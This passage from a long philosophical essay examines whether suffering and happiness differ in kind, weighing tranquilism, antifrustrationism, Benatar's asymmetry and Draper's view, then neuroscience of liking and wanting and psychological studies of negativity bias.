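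A more direct objection is that happiness also includes a demand that the experience continue. Gloor replies that some happy states include no such demand. Sleeping pills, for example, can make people feel wonderfully comfortable, yet few people fight to stay awake to enjoy it. The pills may be a poor example, because the effort of staying awake would spoil the comfort. He also replies that even if every pleasure contained a satisfied wish, this would not settle whether having a satisfied wish is better than not having the wish.

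This second reply shows that the two sides disagree about whether satisfied wishes are good. A man in agony has an unsatisfied wish for his experience to stop, while a man at a concert has a satisfied wish for his to continue. Their states look like opposites, and they differ in kind only if unsatisfied wishes are bad and satisfied ones are not good.

### Creating wishes in order to satisfy them

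Fehige (1998) defends this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. He thinks that, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference at all, and having a frustrated preference is worse than either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his slogan: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

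Creating a wish and then satisfying it sometimes seems to do a person no good. A publican who puts out salted peanuts makes his customers thirsty and then sells them beer. By the end of the evening he has satisfied many wishes that he created, but hardly anyone would call him a benefactor for that. If he could give people a sudden wish for a glass of tap water, together with the water, it would be hard to see how this helped them.

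The tap water example suits Fehige's argument because nobody enjoys tap water much. If the customers have a delightful evening over their beer, the publican does seem to have done something for them, and the natural explanation is their delight. The cases therefore support Fehige's view of satisfied wishes considered apart from enjoyment. They are weaker evidence that enjoyment adds nothing, which someone would have to show to prove that happiness differs in kind from suffering.

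Michael St. Jules similarly holds that an interest gives people a reason to satisfy it once it exists, but no reason to create it. Vinding quotes his principle that "something only matters if it matters (or will matter) to someone". Suffering always matters to the sufferer, but the absence of a pleasure may matter to nobody. Pleasure can still matter on this view. A woman who longs for more joy has an interest in it, and she could sensibly put up with some pain for it. But if her brother has no interest in further joy, his friends have no reason to persuade him to want some.

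Promises seem to work in the same way, as the philosopher Johann Frick has argued. Having made a promise is a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to keep them. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a critique of Frick's work on creating people, points out that the goal "if p, then q" is logically equivalent to the goal of avoiding p without q. So the goal of satisfying any interests people have is the same as the goal of having no unsatisfied interests, and a world without any interests meets it perfectly. We can have reasons of this form to avoid bad outcomes, but never to want a good one for its own sake.

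That seems to leave something out of friendship, though it may be all there is to say about promises. Suppose a solitary man has no wish for company, and a neighbour talks him into coming to supper. They stay friends for thirty years, and he comes to value the friendship more than anything else. By St. Jules's principle, the neighbour created an interest and then satisfied it, which leaves the man no better off. If the man says the supper was the best thing that ever happened to him, defenders of the principle have to say that he is mistaken, or that the friendship relieved some loneliness he had not noticed.

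### A lack that nobody feels

People can also lack something without feeling the lack. Imagine a man, blind from birth, who is content and rarely thinks about sight. A surgeon who could cure him in an afternoon writes to tell him so, but a clerk who dislikes him destroys the letter, and he never finds out. He has exactly as many cravings as he would have had if no cure existed, yet most people would think the clerk had seriously harmed him.

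Gloor answers a similar objection based on Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The fool does not notice anything missing, so being a fool does not bother him. Gloor thinks an outsider's view of the fool's limitations has no bearing on how good the fool's experience is. He could likewise say that the blind man's contented hours are perfectly good, and that they look deficient only when compared from the outside.

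Tranquilism is also only a theory of the value of experiences, and Gloor accepts that other things may matter, such as whether people achieve their goals. The clerk may have thwarted several of the man's goals, such as travelling alone or reading his own post. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, antifrustrationists reject the tranquilist view that nothing outside a person's experience can directly affect their well-being. Fehige can therefore say that the clerk frustrated the man's preference for a cure, even though the man never knew of it. If he would be furious to discover the letter, he presumably had such a preference all along.

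The reply works less well for a newborn baby. Suppose two parents refuse a simple operation that would give their newborn daughter sight, and she grows up blind, content, and fond of pursuits that suit her. She had no preference about sight when they refused, and the preferences she formed later fit the life she has. A world designed for sighted people will still put obstacles in her way, but that makes the refusal bad only because of the obstacles. Many parents would think that seeing the sea, or her brother's face, would also have been good for her, even though she would never have missed it.

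These cases suggest that a felt demand shows how urgent a change is for a person, not how much good it would do. Emptying a full bladder is far more urgent than securing a pension, but the pension may make a much bigger difference to how well the person's life goes. Metzinger has good reason to say that suffering is typically more urgent than missing happiness, which helps explain the force of Popper's remark that suffering makes a direct appeal for help. A man with toothache cannot comfortably wait until next month for relief, whereas a contented man can hear a concert next month instead and lose very little. But if the choice is between relief now and a concert that will never be repeated, we cannot judge from the toothache's urgency which would do more good.

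The step from urgency to a difference in kind requires Gloor's further claim that an experience without cravings cannot be improved. Great joys are the obvious difficulty, and Gloor mentions holding one's newborn child for the first time and reuniting with the love of one's life after years of separation. He replies that these moments owe much of their appeal to what they mean in the person's life. If fake memories produced the same feelings, he thinks, their appeal would be more like that of eating pizza instead of potatoes.

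Joy seems less valuable without the meaning, but not obviously worthless. Many people would still choose an hour of fake-memory rapture over an hour of quiet contentment, if it had no other effects. Gloor's test supports Mathison's view that happiness may have to meet conditions that suffering does not, since fake memories would not make grief any less bad. This is a difference in kind, but a more modest one than Gloor needs.

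Vinding draws the larger difference as two arrows at right angles, with relief from suffering pointing up and added pleasure pointing sideways. In the four changes above, the man with the crossword would move up one unit and sideways one. Vinding takes the picture to rule out making up for suffering with pleasure, but the right angle alone doesn't establish that. The size of a house and its distance from work are different features, yet buyers often trade one for the other. Someone could accept the picture and still think that enough pleasure could make up for suffering, or that no amount could.

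### People who would not otherwise exist

On Gloor's theory, dreamless sleep is as good as the best waking states because it contains no cravings. He says the same of never having existed, so he thinks creating a happy person is never good in itself. Many people who would not call sleep as good as bliss are still tempted to agree with him about creation, because a newly created person has not gone from a worse state to a better one.

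Parfit asks whether it would be better in itself if more people existed, supposing their lives were worth living. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, he discusses what he calls the Narrow Telic Principle, on which the answer is no. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines someone who can press a button to create a woman called Eve. She would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, and nobody else would gain or lose anything. If the person does not press the button, Eve will never exist, so she cannot complain.

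If creating a happy person does her no good because she had no earlier state, then creating someone who will spend sixty years in agony does that person no harm, for the same reason. Hardly anyone accepts this, so the lack of an earlier state cannot be the whole explanation.

Appealing to complaints seems to work better, because the person in agony exists and can object to what someone did, while a happy Eve who was never created cannot. But this separates the two cases only by counting complaints and ignoring thanks. If someone presses the button, Eve exists and may be very glad of it, whereas if someone refrains from creating the person in agony, nobody exists to be grateful. Counting only thanks would give a reason to create Eve and none to spare the other person, and counting both would give equally good reasons in each case. St. Jules's principle faces the same choice, because Eve's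 joy "will matter" to her if she gets it, just as the other person's agony will matter to them.

### Benatar's four claims

David Benatar, in his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), gives the best-known argument that pleasure and pain are asymmetrical in these cases. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. The asymmetry consists of four claims:

1. Pain is bad when it is present.
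2. Pleasure is good when it is present.
3. When pain is absent, that is good, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. When pleasure is absent, that is not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it.

Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, explains the argument using an imaginary woman, Jane Doe, who will have an exceptionally good life with some pain in it if she exists. In a world where she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, so that world is better in one respect. The absence of her pleasure deprives nobody, so that world is not worse in any respect. Benatar infers that it would be better for Jane never to exist. By the same reasoning, eighty blissful years would be a harm if they included one stubbed toe. Benatar's claim is only about what is better for Jane, not about whether the world would be better with her in it.

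Benatar believes that only people who exist can be worse off for lacking a pleasure, so he needs the exception in the fourth claim. Without it, missing a pleasure would never be bad for anyone. He would have to say that Ash was no worse off for losing the taste of his chocolate, and that a woman who dies at thirty loses nothing by missing fifty happy years. Gloor disagrees, and thinks a contented person without pleasure is missing nothing. Benatar could say that the clerk deprived the blind man of something, whether or not the man ever felt the lack.

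Benatar defends the four claims by arguing that they explain four judgements. Most people think they have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It sounds odd to have a child in order to benefit that child, but not to decide against having one because the child would suffer. Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having brought her into a life of suffering, but nobody can regret not having a happy child for that child's sake. And we are sad about suffering people in distant countries, but not about the happy people missing from uninhabited islands. He challenges his critics to explain all four judgements, and argues that a single explanation is better than several.

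The philosopher Elizabeth Harman offers a simpler explanation than Benatar's. She thinks our reasons not to cause suffering are much stronger than our reasons to cause good experiences, so we have a strong reason not to create miserable people and only a weak one to create happy people. Draper objects that this does not distinguish between making an existing person happy and creating a new happy person. Saving a young woman who would go on to have decades of happiness seems much more important than having a baby who would have as many. Benatar can explain this, because death would deprive the young woman, while nobody is deprived if the baby is never conceived.

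Ben Bradley thinks the four claims contradict one another. If calling pleasure good means that it is better than its absence, then its absence must be worse than its presence, whether or not anybody exists to be deprived. Benatar replies that pleasure is better than its absence only where the absence deprives someone. Bradley also considers taking "good" to mean better than indifferent. Jane's absent pleasure is neither good nor bad, so it must be indifferent, and her actual pleasure would then be better than its absence. Existing would therefore be better than not existing in one respect, which Benatar denies.

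### When the value of pleasure depends on existing

Draper accepts the four claims but denies that it is better never to exist. She thinks the claims follow from a deeper difference between pain and pleasure. A person's pain is bad whether or not the person ever exists, so it counts against creating them, while their pleasure is good only if they exist at some time.

This means we cannot rank the two outcomes until we know which is actual. Suppose Jane's life would contain 100 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. If she exists, her pleasure has value, and her life scores 90 against 0 for never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value but the prospect of her pain still counts, so her life scores −10 against 0. These rankings conflict, and Draper sees no reason to prefer either, so she concludes that Jane's existence and non-existence are incomparable, meaning that neither is better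 and they are not equally good. If Jane's life would instead contain 10 units of pleasure and 100 of pain, it scores −90 by one standard and −100 by the other. By either standard it would be better if she never existed, so Draper can explain why people should not create miserable lives without concluding that they should not create happy ones.

Benatar could insist on using only the standards that apply whether or not Jane exists. These include the badness of her pain but not the goodness of her pleasure, so they favour her never existing. Draper rejects this method because it conflicts with the common-sense judgement that a very good life is not worse than none. The objection is reasonable, but Benatar already rejects that judgement. His position is harder to accept when applied to a world containing only Adam and Eve, who both lead blissful lives. He would have to say that adding even more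 blissful people would make things worse if they had any pain at all.

A simpler alternative is that an outcome with an additional happy person is exactly as good as one without them. Jan Narveson held a view of this kind, and John Broome showed that it leads to a contradiction unless we restrict it. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child at welfare 5, or the same child at 10. If having no child is exactly as good as each of the other options, then having the child at 5 must be exactly as good as having the child at 10. But the child is better off at 10, and nobody is worse off. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) avoids this by applying the neutral verdict only when no other available outcome would be better for the additional person. The couple may then be neutral between no child and a child at 10, but not between no child and a child at 5. Draper's approach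 also avoids the contradiction, because two outcomes can each be incomparable with a third while one of them is better than the other.

Draper's approach has a drawback when the choice is between different people. Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now and gives him a bad start in a life that is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child with a better start. Most people think she should have waited. But each child would exist in only one of the outcomes, so Draper has to say that the outcomes are incomparable in their value for the children. She can say that waiting would make the world impersonally better, but she doubts that this makes it wrong for the girl not to wait. She also admits that the difference her approach rests on, between the conditional value of pleasure and the unconditional badness of pain, is extremely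 puzzling.

If she is right, suffering and happiness do differ in kind, but the difference affects only decisions about whom to create. Once somebody exists, the condition holds and their pleasure has its full value. The difference may therefore matter a great deal to a couple deciding whether to have a child, but not at all to someone deciding between one neighbour's dental appointment and another's concert, since both neighbours exist and have an earlier state to move from. The one with toothache feels a need for change that the other does not, which makes the appointment more urgent. That need makes relief and happiness different in kind for these two only if Gloor is right that a contented hour cannot get any better.

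## How pleasure and pain relate to desire and to the brain

Gloor and Metzinger think that suffering demands change and happiness does not, an idea they reached mostly by reflecting on what the two are like. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. He thinks brain research can provide definitive evidence that pleasure and pain are two types of experience rather than two ends of one scale.

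### Three symmetries

Shriver distinguishes three claims that people might have in mind when they call pleasure and pain symmetrical. Epicurean symmetry is the claim that pleasure is the absence of pain, so reducing one increases the other. Benthamic symmetry is the claim that a unit of enjoyment raises a person's well-being as much as a unit of suffering lowers it. Sidgwickian symmetry is the claim that any true statement about how enjoyment relates to well-being stays true if we replace "enjoyment" with "suffering" and "well-being" with "ill-being".

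Those who believe in a difference in weight deny Benthamic symmetry, and those who believe in a difference in kind deny Sidgwickian symmetry. The names are only loosely accurate. Epicurus seems to have accepted that some pleasures relieve no pain, so the Epicurean label fits Schopenhauer better than Epicurus himself. Shriver also admits that Sidgwick's remark about "obvious changes of phrase" was meant more narrowly than the principle Shriver builds on it.

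Shriver argues against Benthamic symmetry by citing psychological findings that bad events affect people more than good ones. He recognizes that Griffin's point about units threatens this argument, since a critic can always say the pleasures were smaller than we thought. Shriver replies that we should rescale the units only if we already have reason to think pleasure and pain contribute to well-being in similar ways. His case therefore depends on showing that they do not, which means refuting Sidgwickian symmetry.

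### Where unpleasantness and pleasure come from

Epicurean symmetry would be plausible if pleasure and pain were different states of the same parts of the brain. A review by the neuroscientists Siri Leknes and Irene Tracey, which Shriver cites, lists sixteen regions that are active during both. But a scan showing that a region is more active doesn't show whether its cells are exciting or inhibiting other cells, or whether the feeling depends on them. A better test is to damage or stimulate the region and see whether the feeling changes.

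Pain involves at least two pathways. Activity in the sensory pathway determines where a pain seems to be, whether it burns or cuts, and how strong it is, while activity in the affective pathway determines how much it bothers the person. Morphine seems to act more on the affective pathway, and people who take it often say they still feel the pain but mind it less. Patients say much the same after surgery on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal part of the brain. Damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, can cause pain asymbolia, in which people recognise pain but show no aversion to it, and may laugh when a doctor pricks one hand with a pin and then hold out the other.

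Experiments on animals support this division. When Johansen and Fields injected a chemical that excites nerve cells into the anterior cingulate of rats, the rats avoided the place where they had received it, although nothing had hurt them. When an injection inhibited the cells, rats did not avoid a place where they had been hurt. Monkeys with damage to an area closely connected to the insula could still identify painful stimuli but no longer tried to escape them.

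Healthy people can also distinguish how intense a pain is from how unpleasant it is. In *Gamma Band Oscillations Reflect Sensory and Affective Dimensions of Pain*, volunteers saw a negative, neutral or positive picture with each painful stimulus. Their average rating of the pain's intensity did not differ significantly between negative pictures (31.5) and positive ones (30.4), but their rating of its unpleasantness was lower with positive pictures (29.7) than with negative ones (36.6).

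A person with asymbolia may feel a strong pain sensation without suffering at all, so the strength of the sensation cannot be the amount of suffering. Anyone trying to match a pleasure with an equally intense pain therefore has to compare how pleasant one is with how unpleasant the other is. But when people rate unpleasantness rather than the strength of the sensation, it is harder to be sure that they are not already judging how bad the pain is.

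The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have identified hedonic hotspots, small areas where stimulation strengthens an animal's pleasure reactions. Shriver lists the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, both deep in the front of the brain, and the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. Of these, only the ventral pallidum also seems necessary for pleasure, since damage to it causes anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure.

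These findings are good evidence that pleasure and pain are not just two states of the same brain regions. They count less directly against Schopenhauer, because he could say that stimulating a hotspot relieves a craving the animal already had. Anhedonia is more of a problem for him. If pleasure were only the absence of pain, someone who could feel no pleasure would always be in pain. It would also follow that a patient whose pain had stopped bothering him was enjoying himself, but the cingulate patients said only that the pain no longer bothered them.

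Shriver also considers whether pleasure and pain might have exactly opposite functions even though different brain regions produce them. He cites an experiment in which Hietanen and Korpela showed people pleasant, neutral or unpleasant scenes, followed by photographs of emotional faces. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, unpleasant scenes helped people recognise angry faces faster, while pleasant scenes had no similar effect. At 1,000 milliseconds, both kinds of scene had an effect. Shriver concludes that reactions to threats do a different job from reactions to good things. This is weak evidence against Epicurean symmetry, because even if pleasure were only the absence of pain, we would expect a pleasant scene not to trigger a rapid response to threat.

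### Wanting without liking, and liking without wanting

Shriver's argument against Sidgwickian symmetry begins with experiments on enjoying something and being motivated to get it, which normally go together. Berridge calls these "liking" and "wanting". Rats cannot report pleasure, but they make characteristic faces when they taste something sweet, so researchers can use these faces to measure liking. They measure wanting separately, by how hard the rats work for food or how much they eat.

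Animals and people sometimes pursue what they do not enjoy. Rats with amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens pressed a lever frantically for sugar pellets but showed no sign of liking the sugar more. Another manipulation made rats eat eagerly even though their faces showed that they disliked the taste. In a study by Lamb and colleagues, former addicts chose a weak morphine solution over salt water, although they reported no more pleasure from it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* proposes that wanting grows as an addiction develops, while liking may stay the same.

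Pleasure can also remain when desire is reduced. Rats with damage to the motivational system still made pleased faces when researchers gave them sugar, but were no longer motivated to consume it. *Trait Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Effort Expenditure for Reward* describes a similar result in rodents without dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, which seek food less but react normally to sweet tastes. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine can reduce the wish for cocaine without reducing the pleasure it gives. According to Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), many patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease give normal ratings to the pleasure of eating ice cream, yet attach little value to any of the pleasures in their lives.

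Shriver's argument for an asymmetry between pleasure and pain depends more on these cases of pleasure without motivation than on the addicts. An addict may pursue a drug he does not enjoy, but someone may also flee a spider that would not have hurt her. Motivation can occur without the matching feeling for both pleasure and pain, so such cases are no evidence of an asymmetry.

The addicts are a problem for anyone who measures pleasure by choice, as Bentham did and as Skyrms and Narens do. By that method, a man who prefers weak morphine to salt water must get more pleasure from the morphine. He says he doesn't, and the experiments on rats give us a reason to believe him.

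### The argument from desire

Shriver's main argument can be put in four steps:

1. Suffering is unpleasant. An experience that is not unpleasant is not suffering.
2. Given human psychology, nobody can suffer without having some desire for the suffering to end.
3. People can feel intense pleasure without wanting it to continue, and can satisfy a strong desire with very little pleasure.
4. Suffering therefore has a necessary connection with desire that enjoyment lacks, and we cannot assume that the two matter for well-being in the same way.

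The desire in the second step need not be the person's strongest. A captured soldier under torture may have a stronger desire not to betray his comrades, but he still wants the pain to stop. Shriver's evidence for this step is that the anterior cingulate and the insula seem to be responsible for both the unpleasantness of pain and the desire to avoid it. Damage to these regions removes both.

Shriver thinks this makes suffering easier to compare between people than pleasure. Suppose one person gets a lot of pleasure from cake but has little desire for a slice, while another badly wants a slice but would hardly enjoy it. He finds it difficult to say which of them would benefit more. Suffering doesn't raise this problem, because the worse an experience feels, the more the person wants to avoid it. He still thinks people can sensibly weigh pleasure against pain within their own lives, as when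 they decide that a party is worth the next day's hangover.

The cake example is a puzzle only for someone who thinks that both pleasure and desire determine how well a person's life goes. If well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, the person who would enjoy the cake more benefits more, however much either of them wants it. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, the other person benefits more. Neuroscience cannot establish which theory is true. Sidgwickian symmetry is a claim about how enjoyment and suffering relate to well-being, so their relation to desire counts against it only if desire affects well-being. A hedonist would say that a woman enjoying the sun on her face benefits just as much whether or not she wants it to continue.

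The word "suffering" may also make the second step look stronger than it is. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the opposite of pleasure is unpleasantness, and that suffering is probably unpleasantness together with a desire. If so, suffering includes a desire by definition, just as a pleasure together with a desire for more of it does, and we learn nothing about how good and bad feelings differ. The fair question is whether an experience can be unpleasant without the person wanting it to stop, just as an experience can be pleasant without the person wanting it to continue.

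"Desire" also has more than one meaning. The dopamine experiments are about motivational salience, a mechanism that draws attention and action towards something. A patient who feels no such pull towards ice cream might still think, if asked, that he would like his enjoyment to last. To show that pleasure can occur without any desire, Shriver would have to rule out this kind of desire too.

### Whether unpleasantness can occur without aversion

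The philosopher Jennifer Corns (2014), in *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, argues from ordinary cases and from neuroscience that unpleasantness and motivation "doubly dissociate", meaning that either can occur without the other, even in pain. In a talk the same year, *The causal profile of negative hedonic tone*, she took a similar view of the unpleasantness of grief, boredom and nausea. She thinks unpleasantness often causes a desire or a motivation to act, but that desire is not part of the unpleasantness itself.

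In a later paper, Shriver replied to Corns that there is ample evidence of pleasure without motivation to pursue it, but no compelling evidence of unpleasant pain without motivation to avoid it. He had already conceded that the neuroscience was at an early stage and that new results could undermine his view.

Grief seems to support Corns's view. A widow may find her grief very painful and still refuse a pill that would end it, because she thinks it right to grieve. Shriver can say that she wants the pain to stop but wants even more to keep mourning, as with the soldier. That is believable for many widows. But if he gives the same answer in every case, no case could count against his second step, so the experiments would no longer be evidence for it.

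One of his own examples raises the same problem. The rats that ate eagerly while making faces of dislike were pursuing something unpleasant. Perhaps they also had a desire to stop, which the artificial urge to eat overrode, but nobody has measured that desire separately.

Measurement may explain why researchers have found pleasure without wanting but not pain without aversion. With sugar, they could compare a rat's facial reactions with its efforts to get more. In Johansen and Fields's experiment, avoiding a place was the sign both that the rats felt something unpleasant and that they wanted to avoid it, so the experiment could not show one without the other. Asymbolia doesn't separate the two either, because patients neither mind the pain nor try to escape it. A clearer test would be a patient who said that a pain felt awful but had no inclination to end it, even when nothing else was at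 stake. Until researchers have looked for such patients as carefully as they have looked for pleasure without wanting, the lack of examples is only modest evidence for Shriver's view.

### Pains that feel pleasant

Pleasure and unpleasantness may depend on different brain regions, but they affect each other and share much of their chemistry. The brain releases its own opioids during both painful and pleasant events. Opioids make sweet food taste better and pain less unpleasant, and naloxone, a drug that blocks them, can reduce the pleasure of eating and of sex. Pleasant music can ease pain. Mice in pain eat less of a food they normally like, and morphine restores their appetite. Dopamine cells fire in bursts when something pleasant happens and briefly fall quiet when something unpleasant does, as if the two were opposite ends of one scale. But prolonged pain can also release dopamine.

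Some neuroscientists infer that the brain compares pleasures with pains in a "common currency". An animal that can reach food only by getting hurt has to decide whether the food is worth the pain, and it could hardly do so unless pleasure and pain both affected the decision.

Pleasure and pain come closest in relief. Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of context*, applied heat to the arms of 16 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. In one session, a cue on a screen signalled harmless warmth, but half the time the volunteers got moderately painful heat, averaging 49 degrees Celsius. In the other session, the cue signalled intense pain, averaging 53 degrees, but half the time they got the same moderate heat. When this happened, an arrow signalled as the heat began that it was not what they had expected. They rated each sensation on a line from "very painful" to "very pleasant",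 which the researchers converted to a scale from −5 to +5.

On average, the volunteers rated the moderate heat as painful (−1.2) when the alternative was harmless warmth, but as pleasant (+1.1) when the alternative was intense pain. In the second case they also sweated less in response to the heat, and activity fell in the insula and part of the anterior cingulate and rose in regions that respond to rewards. Volunteers who were more relieved to have escaped the intense pain tended to rate the heat as more pleasant.

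A defender of the absence view could say that the volunteers were only losing their dread, which was about twice as strong when they expected intense pain. But losing dread should bring them up to neutral at most, and the average rating was above the neutral point the researchers marked on the line. Some volunteers may have used "pleasant" to mean "better than I feared". The changes in sweating and brain activity suggest that the heat did feel different, though not that it felt good in itself.

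If relief is a pleasure in its own right, ending a pain can benefit someone by more than the pain removed. Suppose a dentist takes a patient from −10 to 0, and the sudden end of the pain also gives her ten minutes at +4. If we compare her with a contented man at a concert and count only the ten units of pain she lost, we will underestimate her benefit. This extra pleasure may partly explain why relief seems to do more good than an equal gain in happiness, and someone who thinks removing suffering and adding equal happiness are equally good can accept that.

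### One scale or two

Brain imaging might show whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings lie on one scale, but the results so far are mixed. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* describes a large analysis of earlier imaging studies that tested whether a single system becomes steadily more or less active as feelings go from unpleasant to pleasant, whether good and bad feelings have separate systems, or whether a flexible set of regions responds to both. The analysis clearly favoured the flexible set, though the researchers acknowledged that these regions might partly be responding to emotional arousal, which pleasure and pain have in common.

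Other studies have found more separation between pleasure and pain. *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* reports that pleasant and painful touch activate different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, and of the anterior cingulate. That may partly explain the sixteen shared regions in Leknes and Tracey's list, since two neighbouring groups of cells can look like one region on a coarse map. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* reports only one region, near the top of the back of the brain, where activity followed a straight line from unpleasant to pleasant. Elsewhere, activity tracked either how positive or how negative something was. Other research has linked that region with number lines, so it may have been placing a feeling on a scale rather than producing it.

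Recordings from individual cells in animals give similar results. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (Mohanta and Tye, 2025) discusses six experiments by Biane and colleagues on part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Cells there distinguished one stimulus from another but did not sort them into good and bad. In other regions, including part of the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, cells respond alike to things as different as chocolate milk and the smell of a female. Mohanta and Tye think the brain needs both methods, because a general sense of good and bad helps an animal learn, while a direct link from stimulus to response is faster. If they are right, there is no single answer to whether the brain uses one scale.

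Mixed feelings also raise the question of whether pleasure and pain lie on one scale. If they do, each experience has one position on it and cannot be pleasant and unpleasant at once. Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, thinks experiences that are both good and bad are commonplace. She enjoys a delicious lunch while thinking about what it does to her arteries, and feels proud on an exercise machine while her ankle hurts. But these might be separate experiences that happen together, in which case Sidgwick could add the pleasure of the pride and subtract the pain in the ankle. A painfully hot curry is a better example of a single mixed experience, because the burning itself seems to be part of the pleasure.

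It is hard to tell whether people who report mixed feelings have them, because someone can know that a photograph shows something both sweet and sad without feeling either. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* cites a study by Itkes and colleagues, who found that when people rated pictures as both pleasant and unpleasant, their ratings reflected more of what they knew about the pictures and less of what they felt. This is a reason for caution about mixed ratings of pictures, but it is weaker evidence about curry, where the burning is plainly a feeling. The volunteers in the heat experiment could not have reported mixed feelings about the sensation, because they had to put the slider on one side of neutral or the other.

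### From brain to value

Pleasure and pain could come from entirely separate systems and still be equal in value, just as a pound that a shop takes through its till offsets a pound that it pays suppliers through the bank. A shared system would not show that they have equal weight, because, as with Edgeworth's hedonimeter, equal responses to a pleasure and a pain need not mean equal amounts of feeling.

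A common currency for decisions doesn't solve this problem, because how much pain an animal will accept for food may not match how much the pain harms it and the food benefits it. The addicts' choices are a reason not to assume that they match.

Brain research is more useful for testing the factual claims on which arguments about value depend. For example, the woman at the sink who is delighted by a neighbour's piano is a counterexample to Schopenhauer only if she was not already suffering from some unnoticed tension. If the brain regions necessary for unpleasantness were quiet before the music began, and her pleasure then rose, that would be evidence against hidden discomfort, and it would not depend on her memory. It would not be conclusive, since those regions have other functions and a scan might miss slight activity.

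## The evidence for negativity bias

Shriver's claim that pain affects people more than an equal pleasure relies more on a large body of psychology than on brain research. Psychologists have found that bad events have more effect than good ones in marriages, first impressions, learning and many other areas, and some regard this negativity bias as a general law. Whether the law has any bearing on welfare depends on what the psychologists measured.

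### Two versions of the hypothesis

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed studies from across psychology and concluded that bad things have "larger, more consistent, more multifaceted, or more lasting effects" than an equal amount of good. Several good events can still outweigh a bad one, so they do not conclude that life is miserable. Like Shulman, they suggest that this bias evolved because ignoring a danger even once can be fatal.

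In the same year, Rozin and Royzman distinguished four forms of the bias in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*. *Negative potency* means that a bad event has more effect than a good event of the same objective size, as when losing $100 upsets someone more than winning $100 pleases them. *Steeper gradients* means that as events come closer, bad ones get worse faster than good ones get better, though Rozin and Royzman admit that there is little evidence for this. *Negativity dominance* means that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. *Negative differentiation* means that people distinguish more kinds of bad thing than of good. For example, James Averill collected 558 words for emotions, and raters judged 62 per cent of them to be negative.

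Potency is compatible with giving suffering and happiness equal weight. If losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases, equal sums of money cause unequal feelings, and Sidgwick would simply count the stronger feeling as stronger. Dominance is harder to reconcile with equal weight because it starts with feelings that are already equal. Suppose that losing $100 is exactly as bad for a woman as winning $150 is good. If both happen to her and she counts the day as bad overall, Rozin and Royzman would call this dominance. But she may have been too annoyed about the loss to enjoy the win. In that case she felt less pleasure than the win alone would have given her, which explains her judgment without giving the pain extra weight.

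The same is true of their most vivid example. A cockroach that briefly touches a delicious meal ruins it, but no food is so delicious that its touch would make a plate of cockroaches appetising. The diner loses the pleasure of the meal and feels disgust instead. People who give suffering and happiness equal weight would expect this to make her worse off, and they don't have to say that her disgust outweighs the pleasure, because she never had it.

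### Diaries of daily feeling

In a study described in Larsen's *The Contributions of Positive and Negative Affect to Emotional Well-Being* (2009), 62 people recorded their emotions and the best and worst events of their day every evening for 56 days. Independent raters judged how good or bad each event would be for the average person. Events counted as unusually good or bad if they were rated more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary) above the mean. People's positive affect averaged 0.78 standard deviations above normal on days with unusually good events, while their negative affect averaged 1.33 standard deviations above normal on days with unusually bad ones. Larsen concludes that bad events cause more bad feeling than equally good events cause good feeling.

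This conclusion assumes that the unusually bad events were as bad as the unusually good ones were good. If the worst events of people's days range from a missed bus to a bereavement, while the best range from a good lunch to a promotion, the unusually bad ones may be further from neutral. Larsen also measures both kinds of feeling in standard deviations, which need not be equal amounts of feeling. If one standard deviation were two questionnaire points for positive affect and one point for negative affect, the good days would have raised positive affect by 1.56 points, and the bad days would have raised negative affect by only 1.33. Larsen acknowledges that psychologists cannot yet control emotional events as precisely as they control light or sound.

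Baumeister and colleagues consider diaries more useful than comparisons between events such as a lottery win and a paralysing accident, because nobody can tell whether those events are equally large. They describe several other diary studies. David and colleagues found that good events raised good moods about as much as bad events raised bad moods. Bad events also reduced good moods, but good events did not affect bad moods. In a three-week study by Nezlek and Gable, bad events had more effect than good ones on people's self-esteem, anxiety and sense of control over their lives. Sheldon and colleagues found that people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, but no better than usual the day after a good one. The first bad day may not have caused the second, since an illness or a quarrel could have spoiled both.

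Larsen also studied how long feelings last. People rated their feelings three times a day for 28 days. When someone's positive or negative affect was more than one standard deviation above that person's average, he looked at their next three reports. Positive affect was back to normal by the next report, about six hours later, while negative affect remained high for two reports.

### Where "three to one" comes from

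After describing Larsen's 56-day diary, Shriver quotes a formula from Larsen and his colleague Zvjezdana Prizmic, in which negative affect equals positive affect times 3.14. Larsen and Prizmic suggested pi as a first estimate because the ratios they collected from published studies, which ran from 2.3 to 5.1, averaged slightly over 3. The diary's own figures, 1.33 and 0.78, give a ratio of only about 1.7.

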